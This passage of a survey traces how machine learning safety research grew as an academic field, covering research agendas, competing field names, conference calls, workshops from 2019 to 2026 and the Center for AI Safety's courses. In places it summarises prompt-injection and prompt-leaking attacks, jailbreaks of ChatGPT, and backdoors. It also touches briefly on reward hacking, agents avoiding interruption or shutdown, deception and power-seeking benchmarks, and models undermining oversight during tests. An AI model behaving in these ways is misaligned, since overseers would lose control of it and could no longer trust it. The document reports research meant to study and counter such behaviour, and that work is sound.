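*Foundational Challenges* is the closest successor to *Unsolved Problems*, because it was also written to recruit machine learning academics. Anwar and colleagues posed more than 200 questions, each roughly the size of a doctoral thesis, and wrote the technical parts for readers with a first-year graduate student's knowledge. They also told readers with no particular interest in safety that they might enjoy the problems, much as Hendrycks had hoped in 2021. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the agenda after review.

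Anwar and colleagues differed mainly in writing only about large language models, which they thought raised problems that earlier lists had missed. Seven of their challenges concern basic scientific understanding, such as how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, whether larger models reason better, and which parts of training produce reasoning. Hendrycks and Woodside had warned that research on one of these topics, the laws relating a model's size to its general abilities, could have capabilities externalities. Anwar and colleagues instead made the trade-off between safety and performance a research topic in itself. They also included jobs, inequality and governance, whereas the 2021 paper had endorsed research on policy and fairness but left it outside its scope.

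The Singapore agendas have a different purpose. The first aimed to help scientists and policymakers agree on priorities, and more than 100 people from 11 countries met in April 2025 to discuss its draft. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that rival companies or countries would gain by sharing, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. A student would find fewer ready-made thesis topics in it than in the 2021 or 2024 papers, but a funder could use it to decide which areas need money. Its glossary defines both superintelligence and AGI, a term that the 2021 paper avoided.

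By 2026, some of the difficulties that were speculative in *Unsolved Problems* had become practical. Casper and colleagues reported that models' ability to undermine oversight was now a major challenge for safety testing, and asked for tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested. They also made societal resilience a fourth main area, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

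They were less confident than the 2021 authors that more research would by itself make AI safer. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated sexual images of children, they thought the science was fairly mature and the main obstacles were a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users could easily remove.

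## What names has safety research gone by in machine learning, and what does each include?

Hendrycks and colleagues promoted their twelve problems under the name "ML safety", but researchers who took one up could also call their work AI safety, alignment, trustworthy machine learning, responsible AI or security. The name can affect which workshops accept a paper, who reviews it and who funds the research.

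"AI safety" is probably the loosest of these names. AIES (2024), a conference on AI, ethics and society, put safety on the same line of its topic list as governance, regulation, control and security. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defined it more technically, as work on making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. Research on AI regulation counts as safety research under the conference's grouping but not under the paper's definition.

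### Existential safety

The Future of Life Institute needs a stricter definition because it has to decide which students to fund. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page defines "AI existential safety research" as having two parts. One is analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and what research might prevent it. The other is technical research that could help reduce the risk "to extremely low levels". Interpretability, for example, counts only so far as it helps people judge whether a system might cause such a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations.

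The institute values work on "ensuring that autonomous vehicles avoid collisions" and on preventing racial discrimination by programs that predict whether offenders will reoffend, but does not automatically count it as within the fellowship's scope. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 workshop, justified its subject by the use of AI in "healthcare, autonomous driving, and legal decisions". A student who makes self-driving cars safer would clearly belong at the workshop, but would normally not qualify for the fellowship.

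The same student could qualify by making the work part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. The Future of Life Institute also applies this condition to research that makes AI more capable in general, which resembles Hendrycks and Woodside's rule about capabilities externalities. So the definition depends on the researcher's plans as well as the experiment. This suits a funder, who can ask applicants about their plans, but an anonymous reviewer sees only the paper. A sympathetic funder can tell from the phrase "existential safety" what the work is for, but a skeptical reviewer may respond to it by disputing a premise that the experiments cannot settle.

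### Names that fit existing research

CAIS promoted the name "ML safety", which covers the four areas of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and leaves out most research on fairness and policy. The name places the subject within machine learning, and many reviewers already knew the work on robustness. Funders who know CAIS will probably also take the name as a sign of concern about existential risk.

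"Alignment" has a less stable meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues used it for one of their four areas, while Roytburg and Miller use it for the common aim of safety and ethics research. The organizers of an ICML 2024 workshop on human feedback used it differently, inviting work on learning from demonstrations, recommendation systems and ways of combining many people's preferences, with AI safety as part of one topic among several. Kleine Buening (2025), in *ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, announced a second edition on questions such as how to learn from diverse feedback and what to do when the model of that feedback is wrong. A reviewer can judge answers to these questions without having an opinion about superintelligence. But alignment in this sense leaves out a lot of safety research, including most work on defending models against attackers.

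"Trustworthy machine learning" is the closest to an official name, because ICML uses it for a subject area. In 2020, TrustML held a social at NeurIPS called *In ML we trust* for people interested in explainability, fairness, adversarial robustness and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. That list did not include deceptive or power-seeking AI. Organizers of later workshops sometimes added safety, but did not always mean the same thing by it.

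The name is easy for academics to use because it is broad. It signals good intentions without committing the researcher to a view about which harms matter most, so a funder concerned with extinction learns little from it. The organizers of *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, an ICML 2026 workshop on what counts as trustworthy, argued that researchers who claim a system is reliable or explainable should know what practitioners, policymakers and the people affected mean by those terms.

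"Responsible AI" includes many of the same topics. *ICLR-21 Workshop on Responsible AI (RAI @ ICLR-21)* (2021) invited papers on fairness, explainability, safety and robustness, and especially on the trade-offs among them. An ICML workshop on socially responsible machine learning listed similar topics, including privacy and transparency but not safety. The word "responsible" puts more emphasis on developers' obligations to other people, so it may appeal to funders interested in the social effects of AI. It does not suggest a concern with systems escaping human control.

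Security researchers start from an adversary who wants the system to fail. Reviewers then have a familiar way to judge a paper, by asking what the attacker knows and can do. But this approach leaves out failures that nobody intends. The *Call for Papers* for an ICLR 2021 workshop on machine learning security and safety covered attacks during both training and use. It listed "AI safety for real-world deployment" and "futuristic concerns about AI safety" as separate topics, so authors could work on the first without appearing to endorse the second.

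"Assurance" is a narrower term from engineering. It usually means gathering evidence that a system works as intended, for example by monitoring or inspecting it. Regulators and buyers want such evidence, but a new, safer training method provides none until somebody tests the result.

### What the conferences call it

ICML gave authors no list of topics in 2019. In 2020, it listed trustworthy machine learning as one of seven areas, with accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples. In a separate sentence, the chairs encouraged papers on "socially relevant problems, ethical AI and AI safety", more than a year before *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came out.

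ICML's call for 2021 omitted that sentence. The five examples of trustworthy machine learning were the same in 2021, 2023 and 2024. For 2025, ICML removed accountability and added interpretability and safety, and for 2026 it added reliability.

The other two conferences have treated safety as a social matter. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2024 put it under "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", along with fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy and strategic behavior. The *Call For Papers 2025* kept this wording. For 2026, NeurIPS had an area called "Socio-technical aspects of AI", with no examples. Fairness and privacy were dropped along with safety, so NeurIPS does not seem to have singled safety out.

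ICLR's *Call for Papers* listed "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" for both 2026 and 2027. Its call for workshop proposals also included interpretability and explainability.

Much of the research in the agenda papers fits these headings poorly. A researcher with a better way to detect unfamiliar images may not think of it as a societal consideration and may submit the paper under "deep learning" instead. Even under the societal heading, the paper could go to a reviewer who mainly studies fairness or privacy.

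ICML has also named safety in other parts of its program. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff invited papers on the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community". This explicitly invited safety researchers to argue about their premises, in a track meant for argument, and treated them as a separate community from ethics researchers. In 2026 ICML considered tutorial proposals only on certain topics, chosen after the community had nominated ideas. One was "Safety, Machine Unlearning, Watermarking, and Fingerprinting". Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a model, and the last two are ways to identify a model or its output. Because of the nominations, this topic is better evidence of demand than another mention in a list of topics, though the methods it names have more to do with privacy and copyright than with catastrophe.

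### One paper under seven names

Suppose a student invents a method for detecting backdoors in image classifiers and tests it on models in which other researchers have hidden them. This work counts as safety research under some of the field's names but not others.

| Name | Would it include the paper? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ML safety | Yes | Hidden functionality is one of the monitoring problems |
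| AI security | Yes | Planting a backdoor is an attack on a model during training |
| Trustworthy machine learning | Yes | Robustness to attackers is a standard topic |
| Responsible AI | Probably | Robustness is within its scope, even without a connection to fairness |
| AI safety | Depends on who is asked | Some people would call this ordinary security |
| Alignment | Usually not | The method does not learn or apply human values |
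| AI existential safety | Only with an argument | The student has to connect the method to an existential catastrophe |

The student could make that argument in at least two ways. Finding planted behavior might be practice for catching the "treacherous turn" that Hendrycks described in a newsletter. Backdoors might also be a way to sabotage advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute lists defending advanced AI against cybersecurity threats as an example of qualifying research.

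### A network study of safety and ethics

The names also reflect a social division between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separately the two groups work, using papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. They included NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, five venues for research on language, and three specialist conferences (AIES, FAccT and SaTML). The NeurIPS and ICML papers went up only to 2024.

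One study of safety and ethics research began with 102,329 papers and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. This left 11,831 papers, each with at least one match. A language model then read their titles and abstracts and removed papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by dividing each one's safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. A paper with only safety keywords scored 1, and one with only ethics keywords scored 0. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way, using all their papers in the collection, and linked people who had written together. They excluded anyone with just one paper, which left 4,564 authors in the network.

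Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links were within one community. The rate was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. They also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The 5 percent of authors with the most connections lay on 88.1 percent of these chains. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85 percent of bridging connections to 5 percent of papers, but their results are for authors.

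Most of the concentration behind the 88.1 percent figure comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which would happen without any split between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 percent of authors still lay on 86.4 percent of the chains. When they instead rewired the links but kept each author's number of co-authors the same, the figure was 77.0 percent. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share of chains through the top 1 percent from 58 percent to zero. Roytburg and Miller took this as a sign of fragility, but the share also fell to zero in both randomized networks.

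The 83.1 percent figure has a different problem because the labels depend on the links. Two people who write a safety paper together both have it in their records, so co-authors automatically tend to get similar labels. An author with only safety papers can never be linked to one with only ethics papers, because a shared paper would have to score both 1 and 0. Every link between the communities must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, which makes the shuffled network too easy a comparison.

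People with mixed safety and ethics records made up 51 percent of the authors in the network. Some of them may be counted as mixed because of a single stray keyword, but the figure is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities.

Co-authorship distances give modest support for a split between safety and ethics. Of safety-ethics pairs, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. However, pairs within ethics were slightly less likely than safety-ethics pairs to be this close, at 15.0 percent, so ethics seems to be the looser community.

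The keywords are also questionable. Roytburg and Miller put "interpretability" and "explainability" under safety, but "transparency", "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" under ethics. Neither list contains "backdoor" or "Trojan", so the student's paper on backdoors might drop out at the first step. With the same experiments, it could count as a safety paper if its abstract mentioned interpretability, or as an ethics paper if its only match was "trustworthy AI".

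Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 hand-labeled papers. The lists caught about 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41.3 and 56 percent, respectively. The lists probably miss more papers in practice, because the safety and ethics papers in this test came from the same surveys as the keywords. The language model agreed closely with human annotators about which papers were irrelevant, which addresses much of the false positive problem, but the keywords still determined whether each remaining paper was classed as safety or ethics.

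Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that defining the fields differently could change their numbers, and that people can influence one another without coauthoring papers. Their study leaves out journals, preprints and most workshops. It is reasonable evidence that safety and ethics researchers collaborate less than they might, but the exact size of the gap is very uncertain.

### Why the communities are separate

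Many ethics researchers think that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes talent, money and public concern away from harms that AI is already doing, often to marginalized people. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It is fairly convincing about students and public attention, which are limited, but less so about money, since a donor who wants to prevent extinction might never have paid for research on biased hiring software.

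Safety researchers and engineers complain that ethics research can be hard to act on, because a demand for justice or inclusion does not specify how to change a model's design or training. The criticism is fair for some papers but not for the field as a whole, since fairness researchers have developed formal measures of bias and methods for reducing it. Safety researchers also have vague goals, such as "human values", which is no easier to turn into a training objective than "justice".

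The communities also have different origins. In Roytburg and Miller's account, safety research comes from writers on superintelligence such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and effective altruism has influenced it heavily. Ethics research draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. When an AI system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose objective it was and whether the system is repeating an old injustice on a larger scale.

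Separate venues help keep researchers apart. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, invites work on making systems "more fair, just, secure, privacy preserving, accountable, transparent and ethical", a list that does not include safety. A safety researcher could submit a paper there, but might reasonably expect it to be better received elsewhere.

Some workshop organizers have tried to bring these groups together. *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, a 2022 NeurIPS workshop, was meant to connect researchers in security, privacy, fairness and ethics. A 2026 ICLR workshop covered fairness in alignment methods and in AI agents. The AI4GOOD workshop at ICML 2026 invited people from AI safety, policy and AI for social good.

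Roytburg and Miller go further and propose that some workshops and conference tracks require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They also propose shared benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model can resist jailbreaks while treating different groups fairly. They presented these ideas to IASEAI, an association meant to unite work on safe and ethical AI, and noted that even its call for papers tended to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

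## How did safety workshops develop at the main conferences from 2019?

Safety researchers held a workshop at ICLR in 2019, two years before *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came out, and there have since been others at all three main conferences. What a workshop shows about the standing of safety research depends partly on how hard it was to get the conference to accept it.

### Proposing and running a workshop

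In a NeurIPS workshop proposal, the organizers name their speakers, estimate attendance and list the people who will review papers. Zamzmi and colleagues want enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews without anyone reading more than three papers. Organizers who have run the workshop before must also report how many papers they received and accepted, and how many people came.

NeurIPS recruited 353 volunteers to review workshop proposals for 2026 and assigned at least two reviewers to each. The workshop chairs made the decisions based on quality and, as in 2022, the balance among research areas. Considering balance probably helps a new topic, because its supporters do not have to beat every good proposal on a crowded subject like reinforcement learning.

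Conferences used to accept a larger share of workshop proposals. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* that NeurIPS had accepted 63 of 106 proposals, or 59 percent. ICLR accepted 40 of 122 for 2025, about a third, and the rate at NeurIPS had fallen to 22 percent by 2026. Acceptance is therefore fairly weak evidence that organizers wanted a safety workshop in 2022, but considerably better evidence in 2026.

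NeurIPS now bars organizers from giving talks at their own workshop, and neither they nor their students may submit papers to it. It gives each workshop some free registrations but does not cover travel, so some organizers have raised money elsewhere. This gives an advantage to organizations with their own budgets, such as CAIS.

An author whose workshop paper is accepted gets a few reviews, a poster or short talk, and an audience that chose to spend a day on the topic, but no entry in the conference proceedings. A parallel line of workshops at AAAI and IJCAI, two broader AI conferences, came out of safety engineering. At least one of these published its own proceedings, as dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022) records.

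### Near-term and long-term safety in 2019

In 2019 ICLR held workshops on particular topics for the first time, and Viktoriya Krakovna co-organized one called *Safe Machine Learning*. She and her colleagues wanted to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. To make room for both, they divided the subject into three areas in the workshop's abstract: specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (designing the system to withstand perturbations), and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does).

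Each area mixed current problems with more speculative ones. Specification included fairness as well as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a mistake in its objective. Assurance included privacy as well as interruptibility, which is a concern because an agent that loses reward when interrupted may learn to avoid interruption. The list therefore covered research on biased hiring software and on machines that resist shutdown.

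The accepted papers were less balanced than the organizers had planned. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 35 accepted papers, of which only 5 were on long-term safety. Of the other 30, 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and just 2 were about fairness. Half of the near-term submissions had been on adversarial examples, so the organizers had less control over the mix of papers than over the mix of invited speakers.

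The long-term papers raised concerns that would have been familiar on the forums. David Krueger and colleagues showed that a learning agent can have an incentive to make its task easier by changing its circumstances. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early. In another paper, which had no training experiment, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed requiring AI developers to buy regulatory services from private companies, with the government overseeing the market.

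About 100 people attended. In the panel discussions, participants found several connections between near-term and long-term research. They thought that better interpretability would help with every safety problem, and that an agent gaming its reward could be seen as finding an adversarial example for its reward function. The discussions also included a warning that similar problems may not have similar solutions, because a method that works on today's systems may not be general enough for value alignment. The later campaigns depended heavily on the more hopeful view that solutions would carry over. If they do not, recruiting academics to work on present-day versions of the problems will help much less than Hendrycks and his colleagues expected.

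### Security researchers in 2021

ICLR held *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* on 7 May 2021, a few months before *Unsolved Problems*. Its seven organizers were Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song. In the program, they described the workshop as one of the first attempts to bridge the security and safety communities. This slightly overstated its novelty, because the 2019 organizers had also invited security researchers. The 2021 organizers used "safety" mostly to mean constraints that a system has to satisfy, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians.

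Security research dominated the program of 50 papers. Ten have poisoning, backdoors or Trojans in their titles, and most of the others are about resisting other kinds of attack. Only two have safe reinforcement learning in the title. One of the two contributed talks introduced RobustBench, a standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, which suggests that this part of the field was already well organized.

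Security researchers had not needed a safety campaign to get workshops. TSRML's *Related Workshops* lists one on machine learning and computer security at NeurIPS in 2017, and others on similar subjects at ICML in 2019 and ICLR in 2020. Somebody would probably have organized much the same event in 2021 even if nobody had been promoting safety as a subfield.

The paper closest to the later agenda was *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika, Andy Zou, Li and Song. Li and Song were also organizers, so its acceptance is weak evidence that outsiders found the subject interesting. NeurIPS's current rules would not allow the workshop to accept it.

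### The ML Safety Workshop of 2022

CAIS's workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 used the organization's label, ML safety, and its four areas. The organizers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. It took place online on 9 December, a week after the in-person workshops. NeurIPS had asked organizers which format they preferred, so the online format may have been their choice. Another workshop, *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML, 2022), took place online the same day, and the two must have competed for some of the same audience.

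CAIS offered $100,000 in prizes, an unusually large sum for a workshop. According to the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, half was for the best papers and half for papers that discussed their relevance to reducing catastrophic or existential risks. That discussion had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or strategies for reducing it. The whole workshop cost about $110,000, and CAIS later estimated that much smaller prizes would have been better value.

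The organizers accepted more than 100 papers and gave ten of them best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay by AE Studio, a software company that won one of the awards. This was about three times as many papers as the Safe Machine Learning workshop accepted in 2019. The prizes probably account for some of the increase, but machine learning had also grown a lot in those three years, and nobody had to travel to take part.

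AE Studio's award went to *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). Perez and Ribeiro attacked the language model GPT-3 with simple handwritten text. They studied goal hijacking, in which an attacker diverts a model from the task its developer gave it, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal its instructions. Both attacks worked easily and required little skill.

Another award went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate at Oxford, as the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* reports. They looked for ways to stop an agent from causing side effects while still letting it complete its task. *Unsolved Problems* had given unintended consequences its highest score for neglectedness and its lowest for tractability, so the agenda most needed to attract this kind of work. AE Studio named MIT, DeepMind, Berkeley and Stuart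 Russell among the other winners. That is a respectable list for a young subfield, although Russell had already been arguing for safety research for years.

The other papers covered a wider range of topics than those of 2019 or 2021. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, summarized about 15 of them. One group tested debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems by having them argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and found that it did not help people answer questions better. Another group altered a neural network so that feature visualization, a way of picturing what parts of a network respond to, gave misleading results. Both papers reported negative results about methods that safety researchers had hoped to use.

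### Paying authors to write about existential risk

The $50,000 for existential risk analyses is harder to judge. An author who has already written a paper on, say, adversarial training can add a discussion of existential risk in a day or two, and a good chance of a prize is reason enough to do so. The appendices are therefore almost no evidence that the people who wrote them cared about the subject. CAIS itself assumed that entrants would do much the same research for their papers as they would have done anyway, and hoped only for a small shift in their later work.

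Papers from outside the workshop show how much answers to the same questions could vary. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether language models could predict events such as missile launches, and included the X-Risk Sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika had designed. Its entry on how the work would reduce existential risk stated only that it "builds towards improving institutional decision making and systemic safety". The sheet also listed manipulative AI systems as a hazard that the work directly addressed, with little explanation of how a forecasting benchmark would do so. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, so even a designer of the sheet did not always use it to argue at length.

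*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) had a rather better sheet. The paper is about finding mistakes in a model that is better than any human at its task, by checking whether its answers contradict one another. In the sheet, the researchers stated that their work could reduce existential risk only by detecting unsafe systems, because it gave no advice on how to build safe ones. They also suggested an indirect benefit: if developers had to get their models past such tests, safer systems might win out over more dangerous ones of equal ability. The researchers had evidently considered the limits of their argument, and a reader who disagreed would know which step to dispute.

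A forum reader had objected earlier, using the forecasting paper as an example, that authors would learn to exploit the questionnaire and that professors would look at the ticked boxes and approve. Thomas Woodside, posting as ThomasW, agreed that people would exploit it, but thought they were much more likely to exploit vague claims in conversation and blog posts, which they could adjust for each listener. A written answer is the same for everybody, and critics can quote it. He also hoped the form would force researchers whose work was mostly about capabilities either to admit this or to make an argument that others could refute.

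Woodside is right that a poor written answer is better than none, but only if someone reads it critically. The workshop's judges had to read the answers that way to award the money, but most conference reviewers have no such reason to. Woodside said he would be a bit worried if every conference adopted the sheets. He preferred to require them only from authors who wanted safety funding or presented their papers as safety research.

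People continuing to think about existential risk after the money was gone would be better evidence of engagement. In an essay written after the award, AE Studio says it is paying close attention to the existential risk from misaligned AGI and considering work on neglected approaches to it. However, the essay also advertises the company's services, and the company's interest may have predated the prize.

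### The socials

A social was a much easier way to reach people who were not ready to write a paper. NeurIPS (2022) lists David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer as hosts of that year's ML Safety social, where people could use an app to request one-to-one meetings. Suggested topics included interpretability, threat models and AI policy.

Safety researchers organized a private event near the same conference. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) advertised a free day of short talks and discussions led by participants, with places for 100 people, who had to apply. An event like this is probably better for people who already work on safety. A curious researcher with half an hour between sessions is much more likely to walk into a social.

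About 300 researchers attended each of the ML Safety socials at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). The center's *AISN #45* (2024) estimated that more than 200 attended socials at ICML and ICLR in 2024, apparently for both together. If so, attendance fell by more than half while the conferences were growing. The fall may not mean much, because the figures are rough, they come from an organization that helped run the events, and the 2024 figure covers ICLR instead of NeurIPS. People interested in safety also had more workshops to attend by 2024.

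CAIS later rated the 2022 social, which cost about $5,200, as far better value than the workshop. However, a social leaves little that others can check. The attendance of three hundred people suggests curiosity about safety, but it is hard to tell how many of them went on to work on it, or would have done so anyway.

### From one general workshop to many narrower ones

After 2022, safety spread across workshops with different organizers and narrower themes. NeurIPS hosted *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* in 2023 and 2024. ICML hosted *Next Generation of AI Safety* in 2024 and *Technical AI Governance*, on technical tools that can help people regulate AI, in 2025. Most of the earlier workshops had no obvious place for some of this work, such as research on how to verify what a developer reports about a model.

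The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also narrowed its subject. At NeurIPS in December 2024 it ran a workshop on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. CAIS reported that the workshop received 51 submissions and accepted 34. That was at most a third as many papers as in 2022, but the topic was much narrower. The acceptance rate was 67 percent, compared with about a quarter in the NeurIPS main track, where it is far harder to get a paper accepted.

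The NeurIPS program for December 2026 includes safety workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Sydney has the third *Workshop on Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* and *Who Verifies the Agents?*, which is on reliable development. Paris has a workshop on the foundations of language model security and *Trustworthy AI for Good*, which shares the name AI4GOOD with the event held at ICML earlier in the year. Atlanta has one workshop on child safety and another on whether people can trust language models to evaluate other models.

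Yet only two of the 102 titles in 2026 contain the word "safety", and one of these is about children. In 2022 one of about 60 titles contained it, so the word has hardly become more common. Over the same period, titles about interpretability or interpretation rose from none to four, and titles about agents from none to 23. None of the 2026 titles mentions existential or catastrophic risk.

Workshop titles suggest that safety has entered the program mostly as a part of other subjects, and that organizers follow whatever technology is currently popular. Titles are a crude measure, since organizers choose them to attract an audience and a workshop on agents may include plenty of safety research. Including safety in other subjects is a fairly good result for the researchers who wanted it to be normal, but less good for those who wanted to keep the connection with existential risk, because a workshop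 on reliable agents can succeed without anyone mentioning that risk.

The third edition of *Agents in the Wild* is probably the best single sign of a lasting community, because the workshop had to compete again for a place in the most selective year.

### From workshops to the main track

NeurIPS does not let workshops accept work that has already appeared at a machine learning conference, so a paper that appears in both places will normally appear at the workshop first, whether or not the workshop helped it. This order makes it easy to overestimate how often workshops lead to main-track papers.

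One paper at the 2022 workshop described a circuit, a group of components in a language model that together perform a task, in this case completing sentences like "After Ann and Ben met, Ben gave a book to" with "Ann". ICLR accepted the paper for its main track in 2023, and it became a standard example of interpretability research. The authors had to submit it to ICLR before the workshop took place, so the workshop gave them an earlier audience but was not how they got into the main track.

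Research on the ethics of artificial agents took longer to arrive. Hendrycks and his colleagues presented *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents* at the 2021 workshop. Two years later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) introduced a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI at ICML in an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. According to CAIS, the benchmark has 13 measures of how agents behave, including whether they deceive others or seek power. The two papers have similar aims, and the later one probably grew out of the earlier work. MACHIAVELLI's acceptance shows that main-track reviewers would accept the topic when an experienced group presented it well, but not that the workshop had persuaded anyone else to take it up.

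Attacks on language models are the clearest case of a topic moving from workshops into the main track. Perez and Ribeiro posted their paper on 17 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote that few people had studied how malicious users could exploit such models. By 2024, ICML had accepted HarmBench, a standard way to compare automated attacks, and NeurIPS had accepted a defense called circuit breakers, which interrupts a model when it begins to produce harmful output. CAIS contributed to both, but many other groups were working on attacks by then.

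The 2022 judges deserve some credit for picking the subject early, but researchers would have had strong reason to study attacks on ChatGPT's safeguards without a prize. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in its first five days, and *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* reported that hundreds of people on Twitter had already found ways around its safeguards by the morning of the workshop.

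## What did the Center for AI Safety's courses, competitions and free computing produce?

Before students can submit to a safety workshop, they have to learn machine learning, find a problem to work on, and get access to powerful enough computers. CAIS tried to help with all three by running courses and competitions from 2022 and, from 2023, giving university laboratories free time on a large computing cluster.

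### ML Safety Scholars

In the summer of 2022 CAIS ran ML Safety Scholars, an online program mostly for undergraduates. Woodside, who managed it, wrote a frank report afterwards. More than 450 people applied, and CAIS admitted just over 100. It had advertised mainly to people interested in effective altruism, and all but a small group of those admitted already had some background in the movement. So the program mostly trained students who were already sympathetic and did little to win over skeptics.

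Students started with the basics of machine learning, then moved on to deep learning and then safety, with an optional project at the end. They wrote programs, took an exam and summarized research papers, noting a strength and a weakness of each. They also read broader material, such as Joseph Carlsmith's work on the risk of AI systems seeking power. Anyone could take the underlying courses online, so CAIS mainly added deadlines, teaching assistants and a stipend.

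The stipend was $4,500, or $4,000 for students who skipped the project. Stipends for the graduates cost between $250,000 and $285,000 in total. The money came from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without a stipend, but it also gave people a reason to cheat. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two of them seemed to have enrolled without intending to do the work.

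Only 63 students graduated, and 41 dropped out. CAIS had asked applicants to confirm they could spend 30 to 40 hours a week on the program, but many assumed this was an exaggeration. Woodside estimated that women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. He thought he should have offered extensions more readily and followed up with students who were falling behind.

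The deep learning material was so difficult that students spent only about two weeks on technical safety, instead of the planned three. The ten-week safety program therefore consisted largely of ordinary machine learning. This may not have been a mistake, since technical safety research requires it, but the same training also prepares students for jobs improving AI capabilities.

In the exit survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think the problem was less important. Every graduate answered, because CAIS required them to complete the survey before it paid the last of the stipend. But the survey left out the 41 people who dropped out, and they probably liked the program less. The graduates had also read rather one-sided material, and Woodside wrote that he would include more arguments against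 AI risk if he ran the program again.

Woodside thought the real test was what the students did later, and he planned to survey them in spring 2023. CAIS's annual reviews for 2023 and 2024 include no results from such a survey. He published a list of graduates and their projects, so an outsider could still trace their careers. It would be harder to find out how many would have gone into safety research anyway, especially since so many were already interested in it.

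### Shorter courses and a textbook

In 2023 CAIS used the safety curriculum for a much less demanding program called Intro to ML Safety. According to *Applications are now open for Intro to ML Safety Spring 2023*, participants had to commit at least five hours a week for eight weeks. The minimum total of 40 hours is about what ML Safety Scholars was meant to take in a single week. CAIS initially offered a $1,000 stipend for completing the course but cut it to $500.

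Oliver Zhang announced another cohort for that summer. The Center for AI Safety (2023) said the two cohorts together "onboarded" about 100 students, researchers and engineers to AI safety, though that may not mean they all finished the course. Forty hours is enough for a machine learning engineer to learn what safety researchers work on, but probably not for a beginner to start doing the research.

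In December 2024 CAIS published a textbook for a wider audience, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, with the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. The book draws on safety engineering, economics and philosophy as well as machine learning. The Center for AI Safety (2024) described it as the first comprehensive AI safety textbook that people outside machine learning could follow, and reported that 240 people took part in an online course based on it.

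A textbook is one sign of a subfield, but this one is mainly for people outside machine learning, the field CAIS originally set out to change. The number of universities teaching from the book would be better evidence that academics had accepted the subject, but CAIS reported enrollment in its own course instead.

### Finding Trojans in image classifiers

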